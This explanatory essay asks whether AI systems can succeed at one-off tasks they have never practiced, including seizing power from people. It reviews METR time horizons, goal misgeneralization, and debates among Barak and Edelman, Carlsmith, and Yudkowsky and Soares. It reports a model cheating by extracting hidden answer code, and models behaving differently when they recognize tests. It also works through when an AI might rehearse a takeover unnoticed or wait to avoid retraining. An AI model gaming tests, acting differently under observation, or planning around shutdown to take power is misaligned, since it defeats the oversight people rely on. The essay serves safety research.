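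Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
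| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

A model's 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons are almost the same.

The figures are rough, as the wide intervals show. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. The table also predates METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, and leaves out several newer models.

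An unrepeatable task with permanent mistakes might call for 99% reliability or more, and METR publishes no 99% horizon. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. (By the rule of three, even 300 successes without a failure would only just show a failure rate below 1%.)

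The fitted curve at least gives an idea of the size of the problem. It has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where t is the task length, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The two values for Claude Mythos Preview imply a β of about 0.8, which puts 99% success at a task length of between three and four minutes. This is an extrapolation far beyond what the tests can support, and the true figure could be quite different.

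A success rate also hides differences between tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would not help with the tasks it always failed. Someone about to give it a one-off task would need to know which group the task belongs to, which can't be determined from the average.

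In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark is too unrealistic to support predictions about AI's effects on the world. He quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, and very few are "punishing". These differences matter a great deal for a one-off task against an opponent, where a single mistake may be final.

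Naam makes a related argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how AI companies use their own agents. He finds that the real research tasks agents can do with 80% reliability are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing. But performance on real work is still improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

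### When skill transfers but the goal does not

METR could not obtain a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) describes a task in which the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, estimates of the 50% horizon range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. Extracting hidden code takes skill with software, and the model applied that skill to getting around METR's tasks.

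An agent can fail in a new situation because its skills do not work there, or because it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) formalized the second kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization. In the paper's best-known example, an agent becomes good at running and jumping through a platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

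Getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same return in every training episode, so the update rule could not favor one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels can reduce the problem because they give the agent a chance to learn the difference.

Greater skill can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world responds. A more accurate model reduces mistakes caused by incompetence, but if the agent evaluates its plans by the wrong standard, it will pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The paper also discusses InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, which competently answered questions about how to commit crimes even though its developers did not want it to. It cites Shah and colleagues (2022), who speculated that this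 happened because the model's training had taught it to be helpful in general.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that varied training is not always enough. It compares two training objectives. Domain randomization, the usual way to vary a simulator, maximizes the average return. If the coin is away from the end in only one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end collects 99.9% of the possible reward, so the training signal to change its behavior is weak.

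Minimax regret training instead tries to minimize the agent's worst regret in any level. The agent that ignores the coin has a regret of 1 in the rare level, so its worst regret is the same as if it failed in every level, and training concentrates on the rare level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when an agent approximately maximizes average return, but not when it approximately minimizes its worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than domain randomization, though they did not always find the policy they were designed to find.

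This remedy needs at least one training level where the two goals lead to different actions, and a reward that identifies the right one. For a one-off task, designers may not know which levels to include. If the intended goal and its substitute first lead to different actions in the real event, an agent could have a perfect training record while pursuing either goal.

### Testing for reliable transfer

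Researchers normally test transfer on tasks kept out of training, but these are usually new instances of kinds the agent has practiced, such as a new set of oil prices. A better test for one-off tasks would exclude entire kinds of task from training. The agent would get a single attempt at each, without resets, and any permanent mistake would count as a failure. Some tasks would include an opponent who adapts, and others would distinguish an agent pursuing the intended goal from one pursuing a likely substitute.

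If an agent succeeded at all 300 kinds of task drawn independently at random, researchers could be 95% confident that it would fail at less than about 1% of other tasks drawn the same way. But a real crisis is not a random draw. An opponent may choose the moment when the agent is weakest, or the agent may recognize that the stakes are real and act differently. Researchers therefore also need a reason to think that the real event resembles the tests in the ways that determine the result. The laws of physics can provide such a reason for a bridge, but not for a peace negotiation.

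Researchers could also measure how fast success declines as tasks become less familiar. Astral Codex Ten suggests a version of this for long-range forecasting, in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then ask it to predict them. If success fell slowly over several levels of novelty, and researchers could predict which tasks the agent would fail and why, it would be more reasonable to trust the agent with a task slightly less familiar than the ones tested. A sudden, unpredicted drop would be a reason not to, even if the average score was high.

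Held-out tasks no longer test transfer once developers have studied an agent's failures on them and changed its training to fix those failures. The tasks have then become part of the practice, so the next test needs new ones.

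## Whether an AI could succeed at a strategic act it has never practiced

The most disputed example of a one-off task is an AI system taking power from people. Suppose a system gained so much control over governments, companies and computer networks that nobody could overrule it or shut it down. Training could not reinforce this success, because the developers could no longer score it and run another episode. They could still penalize a failed attempt, so the only real attempts that could enter the system's training would be failures.

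Practicing on simulated institutions might not prepare an AI for real ones, so it would have to rely largely on skills it learned from other tasks. AI researchers disagree about how well this would work.

### Why planning further ahead may not help much

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argue that an AI probably could not gain a decisive advantage over people through long-term strategy. They do expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering and hacking.

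Their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Work toward a short-term goal produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a program or a chess win. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's value over the next decade, requires planning over years and around many other people. Nobody can be confident that a strategy for such a goal is good until someone has carried it out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal.

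An AI with that goal would be competing against humans who have their own AI engineers, analysts and security tools, all with short-term goals. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, the other run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the AI-run firm can win easily only if its strategy is much better.

They doubt that it would be, because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Weather forecasting shows how this works. Suppose small errors in measuring today's weather double every d days, and a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown from ε to Δ. The forecast then lasts for

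$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

days. If errors double every two days, measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by about 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are similar, since they consist of many people who are themselves hard to predict. Beyond some horizon, the cleverest forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.

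As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

Cognitive ability could matter as much as any other trait for executives, even if the average executive's scores are unremarkable. Suppose a company picks the best of 1,000 candidates based on ten unrelated traits that matter equally, one of them being cognitive ability. The winner will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in total, but only about 3.2/√10, or 1.0, on each trait. The scores also cover only the range of human ability.

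Planning is possible without accurate prediction, too. A farmer can't forecast next summer's rain but can dig a reservoir, which will be useful in any dry year. After ten years, a company that grows 20% a year will be 2.4 times the size of one that started at the same size and grew 10% a year, even if neither could have predicted the conditions in the tenth year.

A defender of the essay could answer that people can dig reservoirs too, because good long-term strategies are often simple. That is a fair answer, but it makes strategy less important for both sides. If simple strategies are nearly as good as any, an AI does not need a brilliant one, and whoever carries out the individual steps best has the advantage. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest at carrying out such steps.

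### AlphaZero's resets

The essay also argues that long-term strategy is hard to train because possible dead ends make the useful training signal shrink exponentially with the number of steps.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, learned to sacrifice pieces for an advantage much later in the game. Barak and Edelman attribute this partly to the small number of legal moves and partly to resets, which let a program try a move, see where it leads, then return to the same position and try another. An AI that threatened a real government could not return to the moment before the threat.

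They conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives and that such systems will not usually develop long-term goals. Their examples include the AI programmer that could plant a faulty test and GPT-3, an early language model. When GPT-3 writes a long text, it could make its later words easy to predict by repeating "blah", but it doesn't, because its training scored each prediction separately.

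### What has changed since 2022

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on whole programming tasks, so Barak and Edelman's statement that it had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is no longer true. Agents also complete much longer tasks than they could in 2022. In METR's data, they succeed about half the time on tasks that take people several hours. AI systems have also caught up with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

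The weakening training signal has therefore been less of an obstacle than the essay suggested, partly because developers can give partial credit or start with easier tasks. An agent can also often turn back when it notices a dead end.

But these results provide little evidence about long-term strategy, because none of the tests involves a plan that takes years and meets determined resistance. A program can score METR's tasks, so they are short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition even if they take a person all day. An AI that is superb at such tasks and only slightly better than people at running a company would fit the essay's prediction.

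The line between the two kinds of goal is also blurry. A reader commenting under Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists often work toward distant goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that many companies mostly care about the next quarter.

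### Long-term ability and aims from short-term training

A system can learn about long-term events without receiving long-term rewards, because its pretraining text describes how wars, elections and construction projects unfold over years.

A long-term plan may also take little time to make. To plan a dam that will take ten years to build, an engineer reads surveys, estimates costs and revises a schedule. An AI can practice these tasks with quick feedback, but that feedback shows whether the cost estimate was careful, not whether the dam will hold.

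Whether short-term training can produce long-term aims is a separate question. If a system has an aim that extends beyond its training and understands that developers will change it if it behaves badly, it has a reason to behave well until training ends. Developers might then learn no more about its real aim from its returns than they could from those of the agent that ran past the coin. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment.

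Developers could also create longer-term aims by accident. Suppose a coding agent hides errors from its tests, and the company finds out a week later when customers complain. The company then penalizes the agent, which may teach it to stop hiding errors or to hide only those that customers won't notice within a week. If the company extends its checks to a month, the agent may learn to look a month ahead.

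Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals. They think preventing this would be easier than giving the right goals to an AI that is meant to care about the long term. They also point out that people would lose control only if nearly every powerful system developed such goals, and roughly the same ones, because otherwise people could use the systems that had not.

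That is a good point if people can tell the systems apart. But suppose one system in 20 has a hidden aim, and all of them behave identically in tests. If people choose ten at random to guard against a takeover, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten has a hidden aim.

In a later comment, Edelman, writing as benedelman, considered an agent rewarded for the predicted long-term consequences of its actions instead of the actual ones. An overseer's approval in MONA works similarly. Edelman called this kind of agent an interesting middle ground, though closer to long-term AI. He was puzzled by the suggestion that it would not plan ahead to disempower people but would disempower them if it got the chance. One possible explanation is that an agent can recognize an opportunity it hasn't worked toward, just as someone who went out to buy bread might pocket a wallet left on the counter.

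### Taking power without a grand strategy

An AI that took such an opportunity might not need much strategy. Barak and Edelman discuss Nick Bostrom's list of abilities that could make an AI very powerful. They note that several, including hacking and technological research, are the work of engineers and scientists rather than leaders, and infer that AI systems need not end up in charge.

This argument is persuasive if people decide who is in charge. A board of directors would not promote its best hacker to chief executive. But an AI that seized power would not need anyone to promote it, and an AI can practice hacking and research many times with quick feedback.

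Barak and Edelman are more skeptical about manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows that superior intelligence is of limited help. Still, a person would do better than another dog, because a person can offer the dog sausage. Persuasion also provides quick feedback on whether someone agreed. It is uncertain how well skills learned from this feedback would transfer, since persuading a customer to buy a phone is very different from persuading a general to disobey orders.

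Their better answer is that people would have these abilities too. Short-term AI could help defenders find and repair security flaws before an attacker used them. The result would then depend on whether attack or defense is easier, and on whether the defending systems really served the people who deployed them, since systems that shared the attacker's aims would be worse than none, however many there were.

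Another reader commented under the essay that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so a convincing argument would have to rule out every such strategy. This is logically correct, but an AI without practice also has to recognize the winning plan among many that merely look good. As with errors in a simulator, the more plans it compares, the more it will probably overestimate the one it chooses.

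Practice on separate skills also leaves some steps untested. Suppose a plan consists of ten practiced steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and one unprecedented step with a 30% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{10} \times 0.30 \approx 0.27$$

Even if the AI perfects all ten practiced steps, its chance of success rises only to 0.30. More practice on those steps would help little unless it also made the AI better at the unfamiliar one.

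### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A sufficiently intelligent AI might be able to work out in advance how to take a step it has never practiced. People have debated this using the example of nanobots, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* replies to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In it, an AI with only internet access finds a way to create nanobots, which let it quickly replace everything it needs people for. The reply argues that the scenario greatly underestimates how hard nanobots would be to create. Even if they are possible, building them would take focused research in the physical world, which today would require the help of leading laboratories run by people.

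An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Nobody has such measurements for the parts of a new kind of molecular machine. In principle, an AI could calculate their behavior from the known laws of physics. But exact calculations are far too slow for large molecules, so chemists use approximations and check them against experiments.

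A designer can, however, look for a few unusually predictable molecules and build only with those, so it doesn't have to predict how every molecule behaves. It can also test a fast approximation against a slower, more accurate calculation. Computers have solved problems of this sort before. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with high accuracy, a problem that had once seemed too complicated to solve.

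AlphaFold supports both sides. It predicted the shapes of unmeasured proteins without a new experiment for each one, but it could do so because it had learned from a database of shapes that researchers had spent decades measuring. An AI would have less to draw on for a machine unlike anything in the existing data.

An AI might compensate for its lack of practice by trying many designs at once. If each of 100 designs had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be about 63%. But if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption about how molecules stick together, they would all fail.

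Nobody knows how much an extremely capable AI could infer from existing data. The newer the technology, the stronger the case seems that the AI would need experiments. Needing experiments would slow the AI down and make it depend on laboratories and the people in them, which would give others more time to notice. The AI might still develop the technology, and it might also gain power without inventing anything like a nanobot.

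### Rehearsing the attempt

A great deal of trial and error can precede a decisive moment that comes only once. In May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 16 kilometers of the Moon's surface and returned without landing. Two months later, Apollo 11 landed on the first attempt, after NASA had rehearsed almost everything except the landing.

An AI could likewise divide an attempt into steps, some of which it could test quietly, reverse or abandon. It would learn from the results which parts of the plan needed correcting. But people, unlike the Moon, might notice a rehearsal and stop it.

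Suppose an untested plan has a 20% chance of success. Each test halves the remaining chance of failure but has a probability d of being noticed, which ends the attempt. After n tests, the overall chance of success is

$$(1-d)^n\,(1-0.8\times 0.5^n)$$

| Number of tests | Chance of success if people notice 5% of tests | Chance of success if people notice 30% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
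| 1 | 57% | 42% |
| 2 | 72% | 39% |
| 3 | 77% | 31% |
| 4 | 77% | 23% |

If people rarely notice the tests, the AI can practice until the plan is fairly reliable, but if they notice 30% of them, a second test does more harm than good. The real numbers could be very different. Even a successful test that nobody notices can't show how people would respond once they realized what was happening.

The AI could also correct its plan during the attempt. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems will learn much on the job compared with what they learn in training. They estimate that a worker reads and hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. At that rate, the training data would take a worker 500,000 years to get through. (The essay says 5 million, but this is an arithmetic error.)

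However, even a little new information, such as finding a door locked, can be enough to show that a plan has to change. Chen and colleagues' simulated agents adapted to unfamiliar conditions within one trial, although they could recover from any mistake.

People sometimes succeed at political acts they have never practiced. Napoleon had never staged a coup before November 1799. On the second day of the coup, hostile deputies shouted him down, and the plan nearly collapsed before his brother Lucien rallied the soldiers, who then cleared the hall. His allies could still correct the plan partway through. He also had precedents, since France had been through several coups in the previous few years, whereas an AI taking power from humanity would be a new kind of event.

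The lack of a training signal is a reason to think an AI is less likely to succeed than its record on practiced tasks suggests. Success would also depend heavily on how well its skills transferred and how many of its mistakes it could correct. The chance is still not zero, and the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If 20 systems each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. In practice, people would probably respond to the first failures by making later attempts harder.

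### Waiting or gambling

An AI that understood its own inexperience might decide to put off an attempt. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 40% chance after another year of learning. During that year, there is a probability r that its developers retrain or replace it. Waiting then gives it a chance of

$$(1-r)\times 0.40$$

Waiting is better than acting at once if r is below 75%. If r is 50%, waiting gives the AI a 20% chance of success. If r is 90%, waiting gives it only a 4% chance, so it would do better to act at once.

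The AI might also neither attempt the act nor wait for a better opportunity. An attempt risks what the AI could achieve by continuing to cooperate. If it values success at 1, failure at 0 and cooperation at 0.5, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. An AI that cared only about its current task would also have no reason to wait for a better opportunity after that task ended.

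An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would have a deadline, and deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. But GPT-5.2 was playing the leader of a fictional country, so its choices may be weak evidence of what it would do on its own behalf.

An AI that tried to take power with a 10% chance of success would probably fail. The failure might do serious damage, but it would probably also reveal what the AI was trying to do. People could then study what had happened, change how they trained their systems and restrict what similar ones could reach. An AI that waited would give them no such warning, because it would behave well while its chance of success grew, and its record would look the same as that of an AI with no wish to take power.

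Mistakes about its own ability could make an AI act too early. If 100 systems each had a 10% chance of success but estimated it with different errors, the first to act would probably be one that greatly overestimated its chances. This makes an early attempt more likely to fail and serve as a warning. But copies of the same model might all make the same estimate, and if that estimate were cautious, they could all wait. Developers would then have no failed takeover to learn from before they faced a system that could succeed, and their precautions would never have been tested against a real attempt.

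## Training an AI to behave safely where a failure could not be corrected

Developers want an AI that would refuse to take power even if it had a good chance of succeeding. But they can't give it that chance, watch what it does and retrain it if it chooses badly, because after a bad choice they might no longer control it.

Developers can reward an AI for refusing smaller misdeeds, such as reading a colleague's email without permission. This makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. Whether it would also refuse to take control of a country's computer networks depends on how far that training generalizes.

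### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Developers can train and test an AI only in safe situations, but its good behavior has to carry over to dangerous ones the first time it meets them. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He calls a situation dangerous if it gives an AI a real option of escaping human control.

Training an AI to behave safely where a failure could not be corrected is not always hard. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

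Carlsmith lists five things that make the problem harder with advanced AI. Developers may be unable to tell whether the AI behaved well even in a safe test, for example if it made thousands of changes to a program they barely understand. They may recognize bad behavior and still fail to train it away, as when users keep finding ways to make chatbots answer forbidden questions. Some safe tests can't be run, since nobody can yet observe how an AI would act after becoming much more intelligent. The AI may also be trying to mislead developers, and they can't read its reasoning directly from its network.

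He outlines a solution in four steps. Developers get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, make sure it isn't faking, learn to predict how its behavior changes in new situations, and give it instructions that rule out taking power. He thinks the last step is comparatively easy and is most worried about the second.

Carlsmith illustrates how the third step could work with an imagined AI that has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins, a football team. The AI could press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, but its developers have trained it not to. To find out whether it will still obey with Dolphins fans, they can leave fans of three other teams out of training and then test it with those fans. If it never presses the button in these tests, the developers have little reason to expect that it will with Dolphins fans.

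This works because fans of different teams are very similar. Carlsmith acknowledges that a real opportunity to take power might differ from every safe test in more important ways.

### What makes a try critical

People often say that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means that an AI behaves as its developers intend, and a try is critical if failure would be permanent and unacceptable. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries about it because the chance of that is tiny. Calling a try critical describes how bad a failure would be, regardless of how likely it is.

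Carlsmith places the first critical try at the moment when AI systems could first overpower humanity if they chose to. He distinguishes four versions of this:

| Who could overpower humanity | What would have to happen | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries | Keep everyone else strong relative to any single system |
| Several systems working together | All of them agree to try | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and keep the systems from coordinating |
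| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Enough of them seek power at about the same time | Difficult, since stopping communication is not enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Enough of them seek power before people correct the earlier cases | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Preventing the first situation can create the second. If three AI systems guard a fourth, the fourth may be unable to take over alone, but all four together might succeed. In the third situation, a war or natural disaster could give many systems the same opportunity at once, so they might act together without having agreed to.

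Developers may not know when one of these moments has arrived. Getting through one doesn't remove the danger, because the next system may be more capable or have broader access.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods are very unlikely to make an AI behave safely where a failure could not be corrected. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. In the "Before" period, no AI has a realistic option of killing everyone, and the AIs know this. In the "After" period, one AI or a group of them does. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

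They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. The country could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still deny him the real job, so his good behavior would reveal little about what he would do once he controlled an army.

Developers could make a weaker AI believe it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is different from the one that will see a real opportunity. An AI that is told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands how it works. Carlsmith partly agrees and does not think developers can rely on fake opportunities.

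Researchers could also study what happens inside the AI to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this requires a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and that nobody could test this theory in the case that matters. They point out that Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a huge range of cases, with only small anomalies such as one in Mercury's orbit, but would still fail for a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light.

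Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes the same change without referring to an AI's hidden goals. It treats the end of supervision as a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. An AI that behaves well under supervision is aligned in that situation, but it may or may not behave well once supervision ends. Developers can safely study part of this by varying how closely they supervise an AI on harmless tasks, but they can't include the case in which nobody could stop it.

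### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses three historical failures to explain why a single attempt is so difficult. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.)

The Viking 1 lander reached Mars in 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its aging battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't correct the mistake. Yudkowsky writes that the antenna pointed at the orbiter, but the orbiter had shut down in 1980 and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. This doesn't affect his point, though the lander had by then lasted six years on a mission planned for 90 days.

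NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that oxidizer had leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight and reacted with fuel. The spacecraft was pressurizing its fuel tanks for a later engine burn at the time, not restarting its engine as Yudkowsky says. NASA had experience from earlier probes and equipment for testing on the ground, and it understood the physics very well. Yudkowsky argues that these advantages brought the mission close to success, but none of them reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in space.

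The third example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 to stop another German invasion. In May 1940 German forces came through the forested Ardennes faster than French commanders had thought possible, and France surrendered within six weeks. The forts were thin along most of the Belgian border because France planned to fight in Belgium, although the essay gives the impression that they also protected France's borders with the countries Germany might invade first. The Germans cut off many of France's best troops, who had advanced into Belgium.

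Yudkowsky mentions that French commanders had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might attack through the Ardennes. The war games gave a useful warning and the commanders failed to act on it, which weakens the example as evidence that rehearsals miss what matters.

Three failures can show how such projects go wrong, but not how often. Germany had only one attempt in 1940 too, and it succeeded.

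### One attempt with many parts

Critics often reply to Yudkowsky that developers will have many chances to experiment. He answers that a project can allow only one attempt even when people can retry its parts. A shoe company can discard designs until it finds a good one, but the whole business fails if it runs out of money. French soldiers could learn from a lost skirmish, but France could not go back to 1929 and build the Maginot Line differently.

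On this view, all the methods that developers try on weaker systems are parts of a single attempt to make superintelligence safe. A plan to have several superintelligences police each other would also be a single attempt, however many safeguards it contained, because nobody could set up a better arrangement if the whole thing failed.

A commenter on the essay thought that "irreversible" would describe the problem better than "one attempt". Failures can do lasting damage even when they allow another try. A company that has wasted its money can sometimes carry on, but with less capital and a worse reputation. France could still resist after the invasion, but driving an army out is harder than keeping it out.

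### How much earlier failures can teach

Other commenters quoted older objections to Yudkowsky from the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks. Christiano had complained that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that earlier experiments can teach developers nothing about alignment. Christiano expected developers to learn a great deal from earlier trial and error. Marks added that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond.

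In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier attempts can teach something. He writes that NASA would have failed sooner and more badly without its experience from earlier probes, but argues that this experience was not enough. One commenter compared the argument to a painter who asks whether her sales will cover this month's rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money does not answer her question.

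Marks replied in the comments that he accepts there will be critical tries, with some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability. But he expects work with weaker systems to reduce that probability substantially, depending on how much time developers have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky has not addressed the most plausible reasons to expect this work to help.

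The chance of at least one failure depends on how much earlier experiments reduce the risk of each critical try. Another commenter gave the example of two independent critical tries that each have a one in three chance of failing, which gives about a 56% chance of at least one failure. That chance falls to 51% if earlier experiments cut the risk of each try by a tenth, and to about 31% if they cut it in half. Yudkowsky and Marks could both accept this calculation and still disagree about how much earlier experiments cut the risk.

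Earlier attempts are also better evidence about a new one when they closely resemble it. Ten successful flights in identical space capsules are excellent evidence about an eleventh with new astronauts aboard. But the same commenter expects the first AI that could take over to differ from its predecessors in important ways, including its design, training and ability to tell a real opportunity from a test.

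### Whether the leap has to be large

Carlsmith, who mentions that he was about to start a job at Anthropic, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the leap from safe to dangerous situations might be smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. In his view, they show that an AI's good behavior will not generalize perfectly, but not that it will fail catastrophically in the situations the AI meets. For example, a program that recognizes cats can be fooled by images that would not fool a person and still be reliable on most new photographs.

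Carlsmith makes a similar point about values. Suppose an AI has learned a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training but not in every imaginable case. The AI will behave badly only if it meets a case where they differ, and even then it might do something odd without trying to take power. Unlike the cat program, however, an AI might have a reason to mislead its developers about what it will do next. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside in the comparison but remains very worried about it.

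Developers could also avoid increasing an AI's capabilities and its access at the same time. Carlsmith suggests making the AI more capable while it has no way to take power, testing the new version thoroughly, and only then giving it more access. In his analogy, someone who has always been kind gets a chance to steal your money, and their behavior is harder to predict if they have just taken a drug that made them far more intelligent.

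He also suggests supervising a random sample of an AI's work. The AI would get a chance to take power only when nobody was checking, but if it couldn't tell which tasks were in the sample, those occasions would look no different from its training. This wouldn't work if it could tell, and developers might have nowhere safe to test a sufficiently capable AI.

Despite these differences, Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm about relying on AI systems with strange motives that nobody understands. All three agree that some failures would be final and that understanding how AI systems work would help. Yudkowsky thinks building superintelligence is a project that competent engineers would know to refuse. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems of intermediate ability can help make the next generation safe, so that people would not have to reach superintelligence in a single step.

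### Models that recognize tests

Whether lessons from tests carry over depends partly on whether an AI behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes a fraction q of its tests, misbehaves at rate c in those, and misbehaves at rate b when it thinks the situation is real. The tests will then show a rate of

$$(1-q)\,b + q\,c$$

If b is 10%, c is zero and the AI recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate is 1%. If a later version recognizes 99% of tests, the measured rate drops to 0.1%, even though the AI behaves just as badly in real use.

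OpenAI said in December 2026 that its models recognize tests more often with every generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A later generation may therefore recognize a test that an earlier one took to be real. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

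cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the company's automated behavior audits, an analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct the audit results.

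*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models were given a task on which they could cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a test of their behavior. The sentence reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

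OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction, Infobae reports. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six heeded the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones.

The models' success depended heavily on how they interpreted the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their test cases only approximately matched real cases, and that six models are a small sample.

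These models behaved better in real use than in the test, which is reassuring, but heeding a warning during ordinary programming is very different from turning down a chance to take power. The two experiments also showed opposite effects, so developers can't correct their test results just by assuming that every model behaves worse when it thinks it isn't being tested.

### Failures that developers could survive

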